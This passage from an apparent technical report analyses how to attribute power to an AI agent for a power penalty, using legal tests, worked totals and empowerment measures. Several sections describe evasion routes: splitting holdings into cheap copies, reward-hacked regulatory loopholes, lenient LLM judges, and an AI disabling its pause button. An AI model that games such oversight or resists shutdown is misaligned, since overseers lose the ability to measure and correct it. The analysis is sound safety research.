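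The AI's lead in persuasion disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a debater's pace, with messages of about 51 words that each took 92 seconds. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with about 294 words. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Conversations with more claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

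The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not carry over to advisers people already know.

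A shift of 13 points on a rating scale is not an ε of 0.13, because agreeing with a proposal isn't the same as acting on it. The donation result is easier to convert to an ε. In Oberman's model, advice can't change the average share of the bonus that people donate by more than ε, so an increase of 21.3% of the bonus implies an ε of at least 0.213 for that decision. The AI produced that increase in about ten minutes, though only £1 was at stake. The figure is also approximate because the model leaves out influence that works by changing people's minds with facts, which is probably why many donors gave.

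### Measuring ε for one client

Oberman doesn't propose a power penalty, so the counting rules and the client's figures from here on are new.

An overseer can't read ε directly from how often the client does what the agent recommends, because the client might have done some of those things anyway. Suppose the client writes down a choice before seeing each recommendation and makes a final choice afterwards. If the first choice matches the recommendation in a fraction $b$ of cases and the final choice matches in a fraction $a$, Oberman's first equation gives

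$$a = (1-\varepsilon)\,b + \varepsilon \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

Suppose 80 of the client's 100 first choices match the agent's, and 96 of the final ones do. The agent changed the client's mind in 16 of the 20 cases where they disagreed, so ε is 0.16/0.20, or 0.8.

The legal tests mainly measure $a$. Shareholders who almost always follow the founder's advice satisfy the British guidance even if they would usually have voted that way anyway. That is reasonable for a public register, which needs facts outsiders can check. But a power penalty based on the same test would count agreement as influence, so an agent that recommended only what its clients already wanted would look extremely powerful.

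### Counting people in proportion or above a threshold

A designer could count a person's resources in proportion to ε, so that the client adds 0.8 × $5 million, or $4 million, to the agent's total. Or the designer could use a threshold, as the law does, counting only people above an ε of, say, 0.75 and including all the resources the advice covers.

| Who follows the agent | Money the advice covers | ε | Proportional count | Threshold count |
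|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loyal client | $5 million | 0.8 | $4 million | $5 million |
| A more sceptical client | $5 million | 0.7 | $3.5 million | $0 |
| 100,000 newsletter readers with $1,000 each | $100 million | 0.03 | $3 million | $0 |

The newsletter readers are the clearest case against the threshold. Hardly any of them would call the agent their adviser, but with one message to all of them it can move about as much money as it could through the sceptical client. The threshold would also have no effect in Oberman's example of a relationship that never resets, because the AI stops cultivating reliance when ε is about 0.47.

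A proportional penalty works in that example. Each round's approval includes a term $\alpha\varepsilon$. If the designer subtracts $\beta\varepsilon$ each round, with $\beta \ge \alpha$, more reliance never raises the AI's reward, so the AI has no reason to cultivate it. The penalty has to apply to the level of $\varepsilon$ in every round, because a one-off penalty when $\varepsilon$ rises would have to outweigh the extra approval from all later rounds.

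Proportional counting can still be too low when decisions repeat. Suppose a client has an ε of only 0.1, and each month the agent recommends moving the whole account somewhere from which the money can't return. The chance that the client has done so within $n$ months is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

which is about 72% after a year. A careful client would become suspicious long before that, but the agent could make a different proposal each month. Oberman has a similar example, in which even a small constant influence eventually moves someone into a bad state that they can't leave. For irreversible decisions, then, the designer should use the chance over the whole period that the penalty covers.

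The threshold is more useful for deciding which relationships to examine. Measuring ε properly takes a trial like the one with the client's first and final choices, and an overseer can't run one for every reader of a newsletter. The overseer could start with a person who has followed nearly every recommendation for a year.

### People are free to refuse

The agent may have power over the $5 million even though the client can ignore its advice at any time. The Court of Appeal took a similar view of directors in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverill and another*. Lord Justice Morritt held that directors needn't have surrendered their discretion, and that it makes no difference if they considered the advice before following it.

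Other courts have given more weight to independent judgement. In 2011 the New South Wales Court of Appeal decided that Apple hadn't become a shadow director of an Australian company called Buzzle by imposing conditions on their dealings. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Lenders in the shade*, such conditions aren't instructions even if the company feels it has no choice, because its directors are free, and have a duty, to judge whether accepting them is in its interest. That seems a fair way to decide Apple's responsibility, but it would be the wrong way to measure power, since a supplier that a company can't do without will usually get its way.

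Someone can also have influence over some decisions but not others. Morrison Foerster's *Acting Behind the Scenes* describes a case in which the High Court found that outsiders were shadow directors of the company Bowlplex, after they had replaced its managing director. But the court also found that Bowlplex had entered a restructuring "of its own free will". An overseer should likewise measure ε separately for different kinds of decision.

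When people use their freedom to refuse, ε falls, so the penalty already reflects their refusals. But a client may follow ordinary advice and still refuse a strange request, so an ε of 0.8 based on a year of sensible recommendations is weak evidence that the agent could get the client to fund an arbitrary goal. The overseer could test this by asking the client to manage a pretend portfolio and including 20 unsound recommendations. If the client would have made none of those choices alone and accepts five, ε for unsound advice is 0.25, and the designer should count $1.25 million instead of $4 million. The client would have to agree to the test beforehand and might be unusually alert, so the true ε is probably higher.

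### Good advice also builds reliance

People come to rely on advisers who are usually right, so a penalty on ε discourages an agent from giving good advice as well as from manipulating people.

Oberman's main result assumes that a plain helpful answer builds no reliance. But in his own example, a driver stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually correct. If helpful answers do build reliance, the agent can lower its penalty by giving worse advice.

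Copying the law's exemption for professional advice would exclude too much influence from the penalty. The research agent gives financial advice as its job, so none of the client's $5 million would count, and the agents with the most influence over money would escape the penalty. The exemption makes sense for human professionals partly because clients can sue them and regulators can ban them, which makes it safer to leave their influence unrestricted but doesn't reduce it.

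An AI that gives honest advice can still have power over the person it advises. Oberman considers an AI that always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. The person loses nothing, but if the AI began recommending something else, they would follow it with probability ε. A designer who wants to limit what an agent could do has to count this influence, even if the agent has never misused it.

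Measuring ε this way partly solves the incentive problem. Suppose the agent explains its reasoning well enough that the client learns to invest, and 90 of the client's next 100 first choices match the agent's recommendations instead of 80. If 96 of the final choices still match, ε falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Teaching the client has lowered the agent's penalty by $1 million without making its advice worse.

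However, the same calculation rewards indoctrination. If the agent gradually convinces the client that a worthless company has a great future, the client will choose its shares before seeing any recommendation, and ε will fall. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this gap is serious, because the AI's advantage came from the volume of claims it made, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

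An overseer could compare the client's present choices with those from before the relationship, but that would count everything the client had learned as the agent's influence. To separate teaching from indoctrination, someone must check whether what the agent taught was true. For investments, a qualified person could review a sample of the agent's claims. Such a review would be much harder for politics or morals, where reviewers may disagree.

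### Whether people belong in a total of holdings

Listing the client alongside servers and a trading program suggests that the agent owns the client, which is false and rather insulting. The client earned the money, has plans for it, and follows the advice because the advice seems to serve those plans.

British law distinguishes influence from ownership. A shadow director doesn't acquire the company's assets, and the register of people with significant control treats influence as a separate ground for reporting someone from shares or votes. A designer could likewise report two figures, such as $10,000 of the agent's own money and influence over $4 million of the client's.

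Influence needs a separate figure because it has to be treated differently from money. It fades, so it has to be remeasured regularly, while money in an account stays there. An agent can return money it doesn't need, but the quickest way to lose influence over a client is to drop the client, who may have no other source of good advice. With a separate figure, the designer could give influence a lower weight, or penalize only increases that exceed what the job requires.

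Money is also a poor measure of some people's importance. A government minister with modest savings may decide how to spend billions, and a network engineer may have passwords that matter more than the engineer's bank balance. For such people, the designer should count what they can decide or access, but only on subjects where they take the agent's advice.

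## From attribution to a number: the tests applied to one agent

Once a designer has measured how far a client follows an agent's advice, that figure has to go into the same penalty as subagents, copies and vetoes. The total depends heavily on which rule the designer uses. Suppose an AI agent has 10 units of its own, where a unit could be $10,000. It also has some connection to six other holdings:

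- a subagent that takes its orders and has 20 units;
- a released subagent with 30 units;
- three copies with 10 units each, which have no contact with the agent;
- a process worth 50 units, which the agent can block but not redirect;
- a client with 40 units who follows a quarter of the agent's advice (ε is 0.25);
- a firm with 100 units, whose work helps the agent's goal but which the agent can't influence.

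| Rule | What it adds to the agent's 10 units | Total | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Nothing | 10 | Only the agent's own holdings are its power |
| Present capacity | The obedient subagent (20) | 30 | Power is what the agent could redirect today |
| Design test or creation records | Both subagents (50) | 60 | Fixing a program at launch counts as directing it |
| Capacity plus vetoes | The obedient subagent and the process (70) | 80 | Blocking something is worth as much as directing it |
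| Shared policy | The three copies (30) | 40 | Copies would use their money as the agent would |
| Advice | A quarter of the client's money (10) | 20 | Influence is proportional to ε |
| Any test | Everything, with the client weighted (240) | 250 | One test is enough, even if it finds only a benefit |

The example and the ways of combining the tests are new, but some of the penalties and measures they use come from published work.

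### Which disagreements matter

Whether to count the firm makes the largest difference, 100 of the 250 units, but it is the easiest question to settle, because benefit without influence is only a reason to investigate. Leaving the firm out reduces the total to 150.

Trials that measure the copies' correlation and the client's ε can also settle most of the disagreement about those holdings.

Two designers may agree on every fact about the released subagent and still choose different totals, so no experiment can settle their disagreement. The total is 30 if the aim is to limit what the agent can do next, and 60 if the aim is to limit what it starts. The higher total seems better for a power penalty, since the subagent is still spending 30 units on a strategy that the agent chose.

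These disagreements affect the agent's behaviour only when the rules give different penalties for the same action. If the penalty compares acting with doing nothing, answering an email may incur no penalty under any of the rules. But suppose an outside backer offers 50 units for a second released subagent. Launching it adds 50 units under the design test and none under the capacity test.

The size of the reward then determines whether the agent goes ahead. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) recommends capping the reward for the job but not the penalty, so that a huge reward can't outweigh a huge impact. If the job can earn at most 20 points and each attributed unit subtracts 0.5 points, no action that adds more than 40 units is worth taking. The agent would never launch the second subagent under the design test, but could do so without any penalty under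 the capacity test.

### Any test, all tests or partial weights

A designer could count only the holdings that pass every test. In the example, only the agent's own 10 units do. The obedient subagent, for instance, passes the capacity test but fails the shared-policy test because it runs a different program.

Counting a holding if it passes any test gives 250. The designer has to combine the tests one holding at a time, because adding the totals in the table would count the agent's own 10 units once for every rule. A better formula gives each holding a weight:

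$$H = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

where $h_j$ is the size of holding $j$ and $w_j$ is the largest weight that any of the chosen tests gives it. The weights could be:

| Holding | Units | Weight | Reason for the weight | Units counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 10 | 1 | It can spend them | 10 |
| Obedient subagent | 20 | 1 | It follows every order | 20 |
| Released subagent | 30 | 1 | The agent fixed its program | 30 |
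| Three copies | 30 | 0.5 | Their decisions have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's | 15 |
| Process | 50 | 0.2 | An appeal would end the block after a fifth of the value was lost | 10 |
| Client | 40 | 0.25 | ε is 0.25 | 10 |
| Firm | 100 | 0 | The agent can't influence it | 0 |
| Total | | | | 95 |

This total is only as reliable as the weights. If the overseer hasn't measured the correlation between the copies, the copies' weight could be anywhere from 0 to 1, which puts the total between 80 and 110. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting 95.

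The client's weight is also less certain than it looks. It is right for a single decision, but small influences add up over a long relationship. Oberman uses a standard bound for a series of rounds in which a person can earn between 0 and 1 each time. If the AI changes the probabilities in each round by at most ε, the total value changes by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The total value can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ in any case, so the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an ε of just 0.05 is enough. This doesn't mean that the client will lose everything, only that a low ε can't rule it out.

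Smooth weights are better than a threshold for the penalty itself, though a threshold would avoid arguments about exact weights. Suppose the designer ignores every weight below 0.5 and rounds the others up to 1. The total is then 90, close to the weighted figure, but it includes all of the copies' money and none of the client's. If a new measurement lowers the copies' correlation from 0.5 to 0.49, the total drops from 90 to 60. With smooth weights, the same change lowers the total by only 0.3.

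The designer also has to choose the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. Naiff and Goel describe a cautious method in which the designer starts with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lowers it until the agent does its job. This works only if some value makes the agent both useful and safe, and if people can tell when the agent has stopped being safe. A designer who changes the attribution rule would have to repeat the process, because what counts as 10 units under one rule may count as 95 under another.

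### What to compare the total with

Naiff and Goel distinguish three baselines: the world when the agent started, a world where it never acted, and a world where it does nothing from now on. Suppose the agent started with 4 units and its operators later raised its budget to 10, as they had always planned. The agent then created both subagents itself. The design test now gives a total of 60, and the agent is considering an action that would raise the total to 65.

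| Baseline | Total in the baseline | Units the penalty counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | 4 | 61 | The agent has a reason to resist changes that other people make |
| The agent never acted | 10 | 55 | The agent has a reason to undo useful work |
| The agent does nothing from now on | 60 | 5 | The agent can keep 60 units without a penalty |

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. As Naiff and Goel note, a self-driving car that stops acting in the middle of a bend will crash.

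They suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a limited period and the designer compares it with doing nothing for that period. If the designer compared the totals at the end of the week, an agent could avoid a penalty by borrowing 15 units on Monday and returning them on Friday. Some undoing is desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. But the designer would also need to limit how much the agent held during the week, because it could misuse the money before returning it.

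Comparing each choice with doing nothing seems the best basis for rewarding or penalizing it, because the comparison reflects what the agent can still change. The designer should report the full 65 units separately, so that a person can review an agent that already has too much power.

### Two agents that can block the same process

Now suppose the 50-unit process can make payments only if the agent and a second agent both approve. Each can block all 50 units, so adding the amounts they can block gives 100 units, twice the actual total.

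A figure of 50 is reasonable for each agent's own penalty, since either agent can stop every payment whatever the other does. But an overseer working out how much the two agents can block between them should count the process once.

Dividing the 50 units equally would make the two figures add up, and the European Commission usually divides a joint venture's turnover this way. But in a penalty, each agent's share would then shrink as more agents received vetoes. If fifty agents could each block the process, each would have only 1 unit counted toward its penalty, even though it could still stop the whole process.

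The same problem can occur within one agent's total. If the second agent is a copy of the first, a careless calculation could count the process twice, once for the agent's veto and once for the copy's. The designer should therefore list each process or account once and record everyone who can use or block it.

Adding the agents' separate abilities to spend the money gives a total that is too low. Neither agent can make a payment alone, so the capacity test gives 0 for each, but together they can spend all 50 units.

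### Adding up resources or recomputing attainable utility

A designer could deal with such combinations by recalculating attainable utility as if the agent and its attributed entities acted together. For auxiliary goal $i$, this joint attainable utility is

$$V_i(C) = \max_{\pi_C} v_i(\pi_C)$$

where $C$ is the group, $\pi_C$ is a plan for everyone in it, and $v_i(\pi_C)$ is the expected reward for goal $i$ if they follow that plan. This extends the calculation for the robot and its subagent in Armstrong's gridworld to any number of members. The penalty would compare the group's average over all the auxiliary goals when the agent acts with its average when the agent does nothing.

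Suppose the group consists of the agent with its obedient subagent (30 units), the released subagent (30 units) and the three copies (10 units each). Each goal in the table is worth 1 point to anyone who has enough units to achieve it.

| Auxiliary goal | Separate attainable utilities added up | Joint attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice that costs 5 units | 5 | 1 |
| Rent servers that cost 50 units | 0 | 1 |
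| Buy a company that costs 200 units | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the separate abilities counts the notice five times and misses the servers. Adding up the resources gives 90 units whatever the goals are. If the group gained another 20 units, the resource total would rise to 110, but none of the joint attainable utilities would change, because 110 units still can't buy the company. The joint measure therefore detects a gain in resources only if the gain helps the group achieve a goal on the designer's list.

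The joint measure also assumes that everyone in the group cooperates, which would be wrong for the client. The designer should leave the client out of the group and simulate them as someone who follows each recommendation with probability 0.25. Including the released subagent in the group would overstate what the agent can do now, because it means imagining a different program for each goal.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power without the list of goals. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. By this definition, adding a cooperative member to a group never reduces the group's power. But the definition doesn't rank the ability to spend 20 units against the ability to block a 50-unit process, because each makes possible something that the other doesn't. Oberman gives a similar example of a wealthy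 but housebound person and a poor but mobile one. To turn such cases into a single number, someone has to decide how much each ability is worth.

For routine use, adding up weighted resources is probably more practical, since an auditor can check each entry. The designer could run the joint calculation when entities could combine passwords, approvals or specialised skills, because a total of their money would not include these. In either case, the legal tests determine who belongs in the group, but they don't measure what its members could achieve together.

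### Measuring human power instead

A different approach needs no list of the agent's holdings, because it measures how much power people have. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving an AI system the objective of increasing human power. Their measure covers a wide range of goals that a person might have, without assuming that the AI knows which of them the person is pursuing. In the version they favour, person $h$ has this much power, in bits:

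$$I_h = \log_2\left(C_1^2 + C_2^2 + \dots + C_n^2\right)$$

where $C_g$ is the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if they tried, with a discount for delay in the 2026 version. The estimate allows for human mistakes and for what the AI is likely to do.

A person who is certain to attain whichever of four goals they choose has $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits, of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the squared probabilities sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the person has $\log_2 1$, or 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options.

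A follow-up from August 2026, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives a similar measure from axioms. With its inequality setting at 1, the formula for combining $m$ people is

$$P = -\log_2\left(2^{-I_1} + 2^{-I_2} + \dots + 2^{-I_m}\right)$$

Two people with 1 bit each give $P = 0$. If one of them falls to 0 bits, $P$ becomes negative however much power the other gains. Under this objective, an AI therefore can't justify taking away one person's last choice by giving someone else more power. The paper also combines power over time and across uncertain futures, with further penalties for inequality and risk.

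In the example with seven holdings, suppose a customer who needs the 50-unit process can reliably attain any of eight goals, which gives 3 bits. If blocking the process leaves the customer with two attainable goals, or 1 bit, the loss is 2 bits whether the agent, one of its copies or the released subagent blocks it. The designer therefore doesn't need an attribution rule, but the AI's world model must be good enough to predict what the subagent will do.

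Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small gridworld, where a locked door separated a person from a goal that the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The test involved one person and one robot, so it provides little evidence about conflicts between people.

The follow-up analyses several simple situations but has no experiments. In one, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time. By the paper's formula, asking for confirmation once raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. In another, the AI tends to keep its pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives.

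The AI may even disable the pause button if it expects people to press it often. In one simulation where the AI's help is worth 10 bits to a person, it keeps the button working only if the chance of a press at each step is below about 1 in 11. This is a serious weakness in a safety measure, because an AI that overestimates its own usefulness would be harder to stop. Nayebi's design avoids this trade-off by giving the off-switch far more weight than the task.

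Both papers admit other side effects. The AI might mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs help them coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. The follow-up says it is debatable whether this matters if people gain power too. A designer who wants a power penalty will probably think it does, because an AI with far more power than people could later turn against them.

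The measure barely reflects this because it uses the AI's expected behaviour. Oberman instead defines a person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the AI says. Suppose a client working alone would succeed at a task 80% of the time and has an ε of 0.25. If the AI's advice always leads to success, the client's chance rises to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.85. If its advice always leads to failure, the chance falls to 0.6. Leaving discounting aside, Heitzig and Potham's approach would use 0.85 for an AI expected to advise well, while Oberman's would use 0.6.

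**Whose power and which goals.** To measure human power, the designer needs a list of people and their possible goals instead of a list of holdings, and that list can be just as contentious. If the designer counts sixteen car colours as separate goals, someone who can choose any of them gets 4 bits of measured power from the choice of colour alone. The follow-up acknowledges this kind of distortion and suggests deriving the goals from the AI's world model.

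Leaving people off the list can harm them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment, the information-based measure of control, while a bystander shared the same small gridworld. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Some assistants blocked the bystander's way or stood on the bystander's goal square. When Yang and colleagues rewarded an assistant for both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in about half of the layouts where they had previously lost out, but the user earned less reward. They weighted the two people equally and found no obvious way to choose the weights.

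The choice of measure matters too. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), an assistant that maximizes empowerment can choose controls that affect many irrelevant details over controls that would let the person attain every goal. In simulations of random environments, the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures is a safe objective on its own.

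Human power could also serve as a limit on an AI that has some other job. One version in the follow-up permits an action only if long-term human power is expected to be at least as high as it would be if that power stayed at its present level. An agent with 95 attributed units could meet this limit if it was likely to leave people's options alone, while an agent with 10 could break it by locking people out of an essential service. A designer worried about both agents could combine the limit with a penalty on attributed power.

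## How the tests hold up against an agent that optimizes around them

The worked totals assume that the agent ignores how the designer counts units, but a penalty gives it a reason not to. If each attributed unit reduces reward, training favours arrangements that do the same work with fewer attributed units, even if the agent never sets out to avoid the penalty. Taxes give companies a similar incentive, and tax law contains a long record of the results.

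### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes legal rules from standards by when someone decides what they cover. A legislator who sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour has written a rule, deciding in advance what is too fast. A ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard, which leaves that decision to a court after the drive. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a court would think and the court has to examine each case.

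The five tests fall at different points between a pure rule and a pure standard. Their placement and the worked figures below are original to this report.

| Test | What the designer can fix in advance | What somebody must judge later |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution chain | Which links count, and their weights | Almost nothing |
| Presumption from shared weights | The fact that triggers it | Whether the evidence of independence is good enough |
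| Veto rights | Which decisions matter, and how to count a delay | Whether anyone can really override the agent |
| Decisive influence | The goals to test | Whether the agent has some unlisted way to steer |
| Variable returns | The kinds of benefit to look for | Whether the benefit comes with any power |

An attribution chain is the easiest test to compute, but an agent can get around it with arrangements that fall just outside it, such as a 49% stake. A test of decisive influence can cover those arrangements, but somebody has to judge each one. In a training run with a million decisions, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 83,000 hours.

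Kaplow treats complexity as a separate matter, since a rule can be as detailed as its author likes. For instance, a designer could train a classifier on thousands of expert rulings and freeze it before the agent's training begins. The classifier would be a very complicated rule and would probably cover many arrangements that a 50% line misses, but any gap in it would remain until the run ended.

### How tax law combines the two

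Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which is mostly a standard despite its name. Britain's, which dates from 2013, lets the tax authority cancel a tax advantage even if the taxpayer complied with every specific provision. The arrangement must be one that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the authority must first ask an independent panel for an opinion. An American provision from 2010 has a similar aim. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

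Specific provisions still settle nearly every tax return with little effort, and officials apply the standard only to arrangements that look contrived. Officials can use the standard to raise a tax bill, but a taxpayer can't use it to avoid a provision.

A power penalty could copy this structure. An attribution chain would give a minimum figure, and a reviewer could add holdings that the chain missed but never subtract any.

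The reviewer could also run an experiment that tax officials can't, because a designer can switch the penalty off. Suppose an agent moves part of its budget to a separate company in 40 of 50 simulated runs with the penalty, but in only 3 of 50 without it. The penalty is then probably the reason for the move, and the money should still count as the agent's. If the figures were 40 and 38, the agent would probably have some ordinary reason for the move. The experiment takes a lot of compute if the agent has to be trained twice, and the two versions may differ in other ways.

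### What the law relies on

Anti-avoidance law works partly because officials can review an arrangement years later and demand the documents, taxpayers fear fines, and every extra company costs money to set up and run.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, include that last cost explicitly in a model of tax planning, where the value of a corporate structure is its after-tax profit minus the cost of incorporation. The same subtraction shows when splitting up holdings pays. Suppose an attribution rule ignores any entity with less than $\tau$ dollars, and each attributed dollar costs the agent $\lambda$. Spreading money over small entities then pays if

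$$\varphi < \lambda\tau$$

where $\varphi$ is the cost of one more entity. If $\tau$ is $10,000 and $\lambda$ is 5 cents, each entity saves the agent up to $500. A company with $800 in yearly fees isn't worth creating for this purpose, but a copy that costs $1 to start is.

A designer should therefore avoid thresholds for copies. Alternatively, a fixed charge of at least $500 for each new instance would restore the cost of copying, though it would also discourage useful delegation. A limit on total computing power still constrains the agent, because running a copy takes computing power even if creating it costs almost nothing.

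Sanctions are less reliable because a short-lived copy may be gone before anyone can impose one. The problem is smaller during training, when a penalty changes the weights that all later copies inherit. The designer can also hold back the reward until a reviewer finishes. After deployment, a late finding usually changes nothing until somebody retrains the model or shuts it down.

Disclosure partly holds up, because a developer can record every message and payment, which is more than most courts see. But lawyers often use documents to establish why somebody acted, and a payment log may not show that. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

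### Programs that search for gaps

Finding gaps in the law used to take expensive specialists. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) simulated tax schemes and audit policies evolving against each other, using a tax scheme called iBOB. The two sides oscillated, much as competing species do. This fits the paper's starting observation that when officials close one scheme, another, potentially more profitable, replaces it.

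Fratrič and colleagues translated some tax and company law into code and had a program search for ways to set up a multinational company that owned a patent. They compared plans that did the same business in the same four countries, so the after-tax profits should have been nearly equal. Some plans were much more profitable than others. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions behind the "Dutch sandwich", a way of routing profits through the Netherlands. The researchers had built the model around that known scheme, so finding it again was a modest success.

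The comparison could help a designer check an attribution rule before training. The designer could generate many arrangements that leave an agent with the same real abilities, calculate the penalty for each, and investigate any with an unusually low penalty.

Language models can work directly from legal texts. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models from 2024 on 36 known American tax strategies, each of which took at least nine hours of expert time to write up. The models received only the relevant law, the background facts and the goal. A tax expert judged that o1-preview produced a working strategy in 11 of the 36 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new, since a thorough search of court decisions and official documents turned up nothing like it.

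Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, studied undiscovered flaws in the law that cause serious disruption as soon as somebody finds them. In 2017, for example, Australia's deputy prime minister was forced out after several politicians were found to hold a second citizenship, which the constitution forbids. Lawyers planted comparable flaws in real statutes, and six models tried to find them. The best, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. These scores from mid-2025 are a poor guide to what newer models could do, and a brief search found no rerun on them.

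An agent under a power penalty would not be told to look for gaps, so a more recent experiment is the closest match. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before amendments closed certain loopholes. They used reinforcement learning to train a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write plans that scored well under each regulation. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a new prohibition. The plans exploited 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. Prompting the same model repeatedly, without this training, reached 43%.

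The model may have remembered some of these loopholes, because people had written about them publicly. But in 20 fictional settings with planted loopholes, the trained model still found 52% of them, and sampling many plans from the untrained model found 61%. Training may therefore add less than the headline comparison suggests. Another language model simulated the institutions and scored the plans, so the percentages may not hold for real institutions.

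Liu and colleagues also varied the weight of the regulations' penalties from 0 to 20 times its normal level. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. Even a penalty 20 times heavier has no effect on an arrangement it doesn't cover. For the same reason, a designer can't make up for a gap in an attribution rule by raising $\lambda$.

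Adding prohibitions didn't solve the problem either. In longer runs, many of them covered only the superficial details of an exploit, and the model changed its plans to fit the new wording while keeping the same underlying mechanism. A designer who repaired an attribution chain one link at a time could expect a similar result.

### Language models as judges

Only another AI system could review arrangements as fast as training produces them. Language models judge legal questions well when they have an expert's answer to compare with. Sadler and Sherburn's judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with human experts on all 25 answers in a validation set, and Liu and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 93 of 100 pairs. Both judges only had to decide whether a response matched a flaw somebody had already identified.

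A judge of a new arrangement has no known answer to check against. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of their 36 strategies so that the strategy would certainly fail. Of these altered strategies, o3 still called 12 viable, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 14 viable, and Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 viable. All three models rejected every altered strategy when asked whether it was legally correct, but the researchers had rewritten the altered steps until the models did so. When the models graded complete strategies, their rank correlations with an expert's grades were only 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings.

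Other evidence is mixed. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared ten models with legal experts at assessing whether AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. Even the lowest agreement score was fairly good, at 0.624 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but some models tended to rate compliance higher than the experts did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions in the written test, though the examiners praised their style, so good writing is weak evidence that a ruling is sound.

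Newer models are probably better judges, but even a small bias towards approval is dangerous because training gives an agent many attempts. If a judge wrongly approves 2% of contrived arrangements and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of 100 different arrangements is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Training will then reinforce whatever the judge approved.

A vague standard also deters less when it is applied repeatedly. A taxpayer who sees a handful of rulings may stay well away from the boundary, but an agent that gets a ruling on every attempt can learn where the boundary is.

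If the judge can only add to the attribution chain's figure, a wrong approval does limited damage because the minimum penalty still applies. People should still recheck a random sample of approvals. The judge should also be a different model from the agent, because a copy may miss the same loopholes. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% of them.

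### Norms written in words

Developers also try to restrain AI systems in plain language. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways and not to join other AI systems, including copies of Claude, in unsafe behaviour. When Claude directs subagents, it acts as their operator or user. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the company's models from accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources as a goal in itself. Both companies revise these documents, so the current wording may differ.

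Norms like these are standards that the model applies to itself. They can cover arrangements that no designer foresaw, which is useful because users' instructions leave much open. In an example from Kolt, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't settle whether the agent may delegate work to other agents or when it must ask for consent. A general norm about power and resources gives it some guidance.

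A written norm is only one influence on what a model does. Arbel and colleagues list several others, including reinforcement learning and accumulated memories, and note that no human fully controls the mix. A written norm also doesn't give an overseer a number to track.

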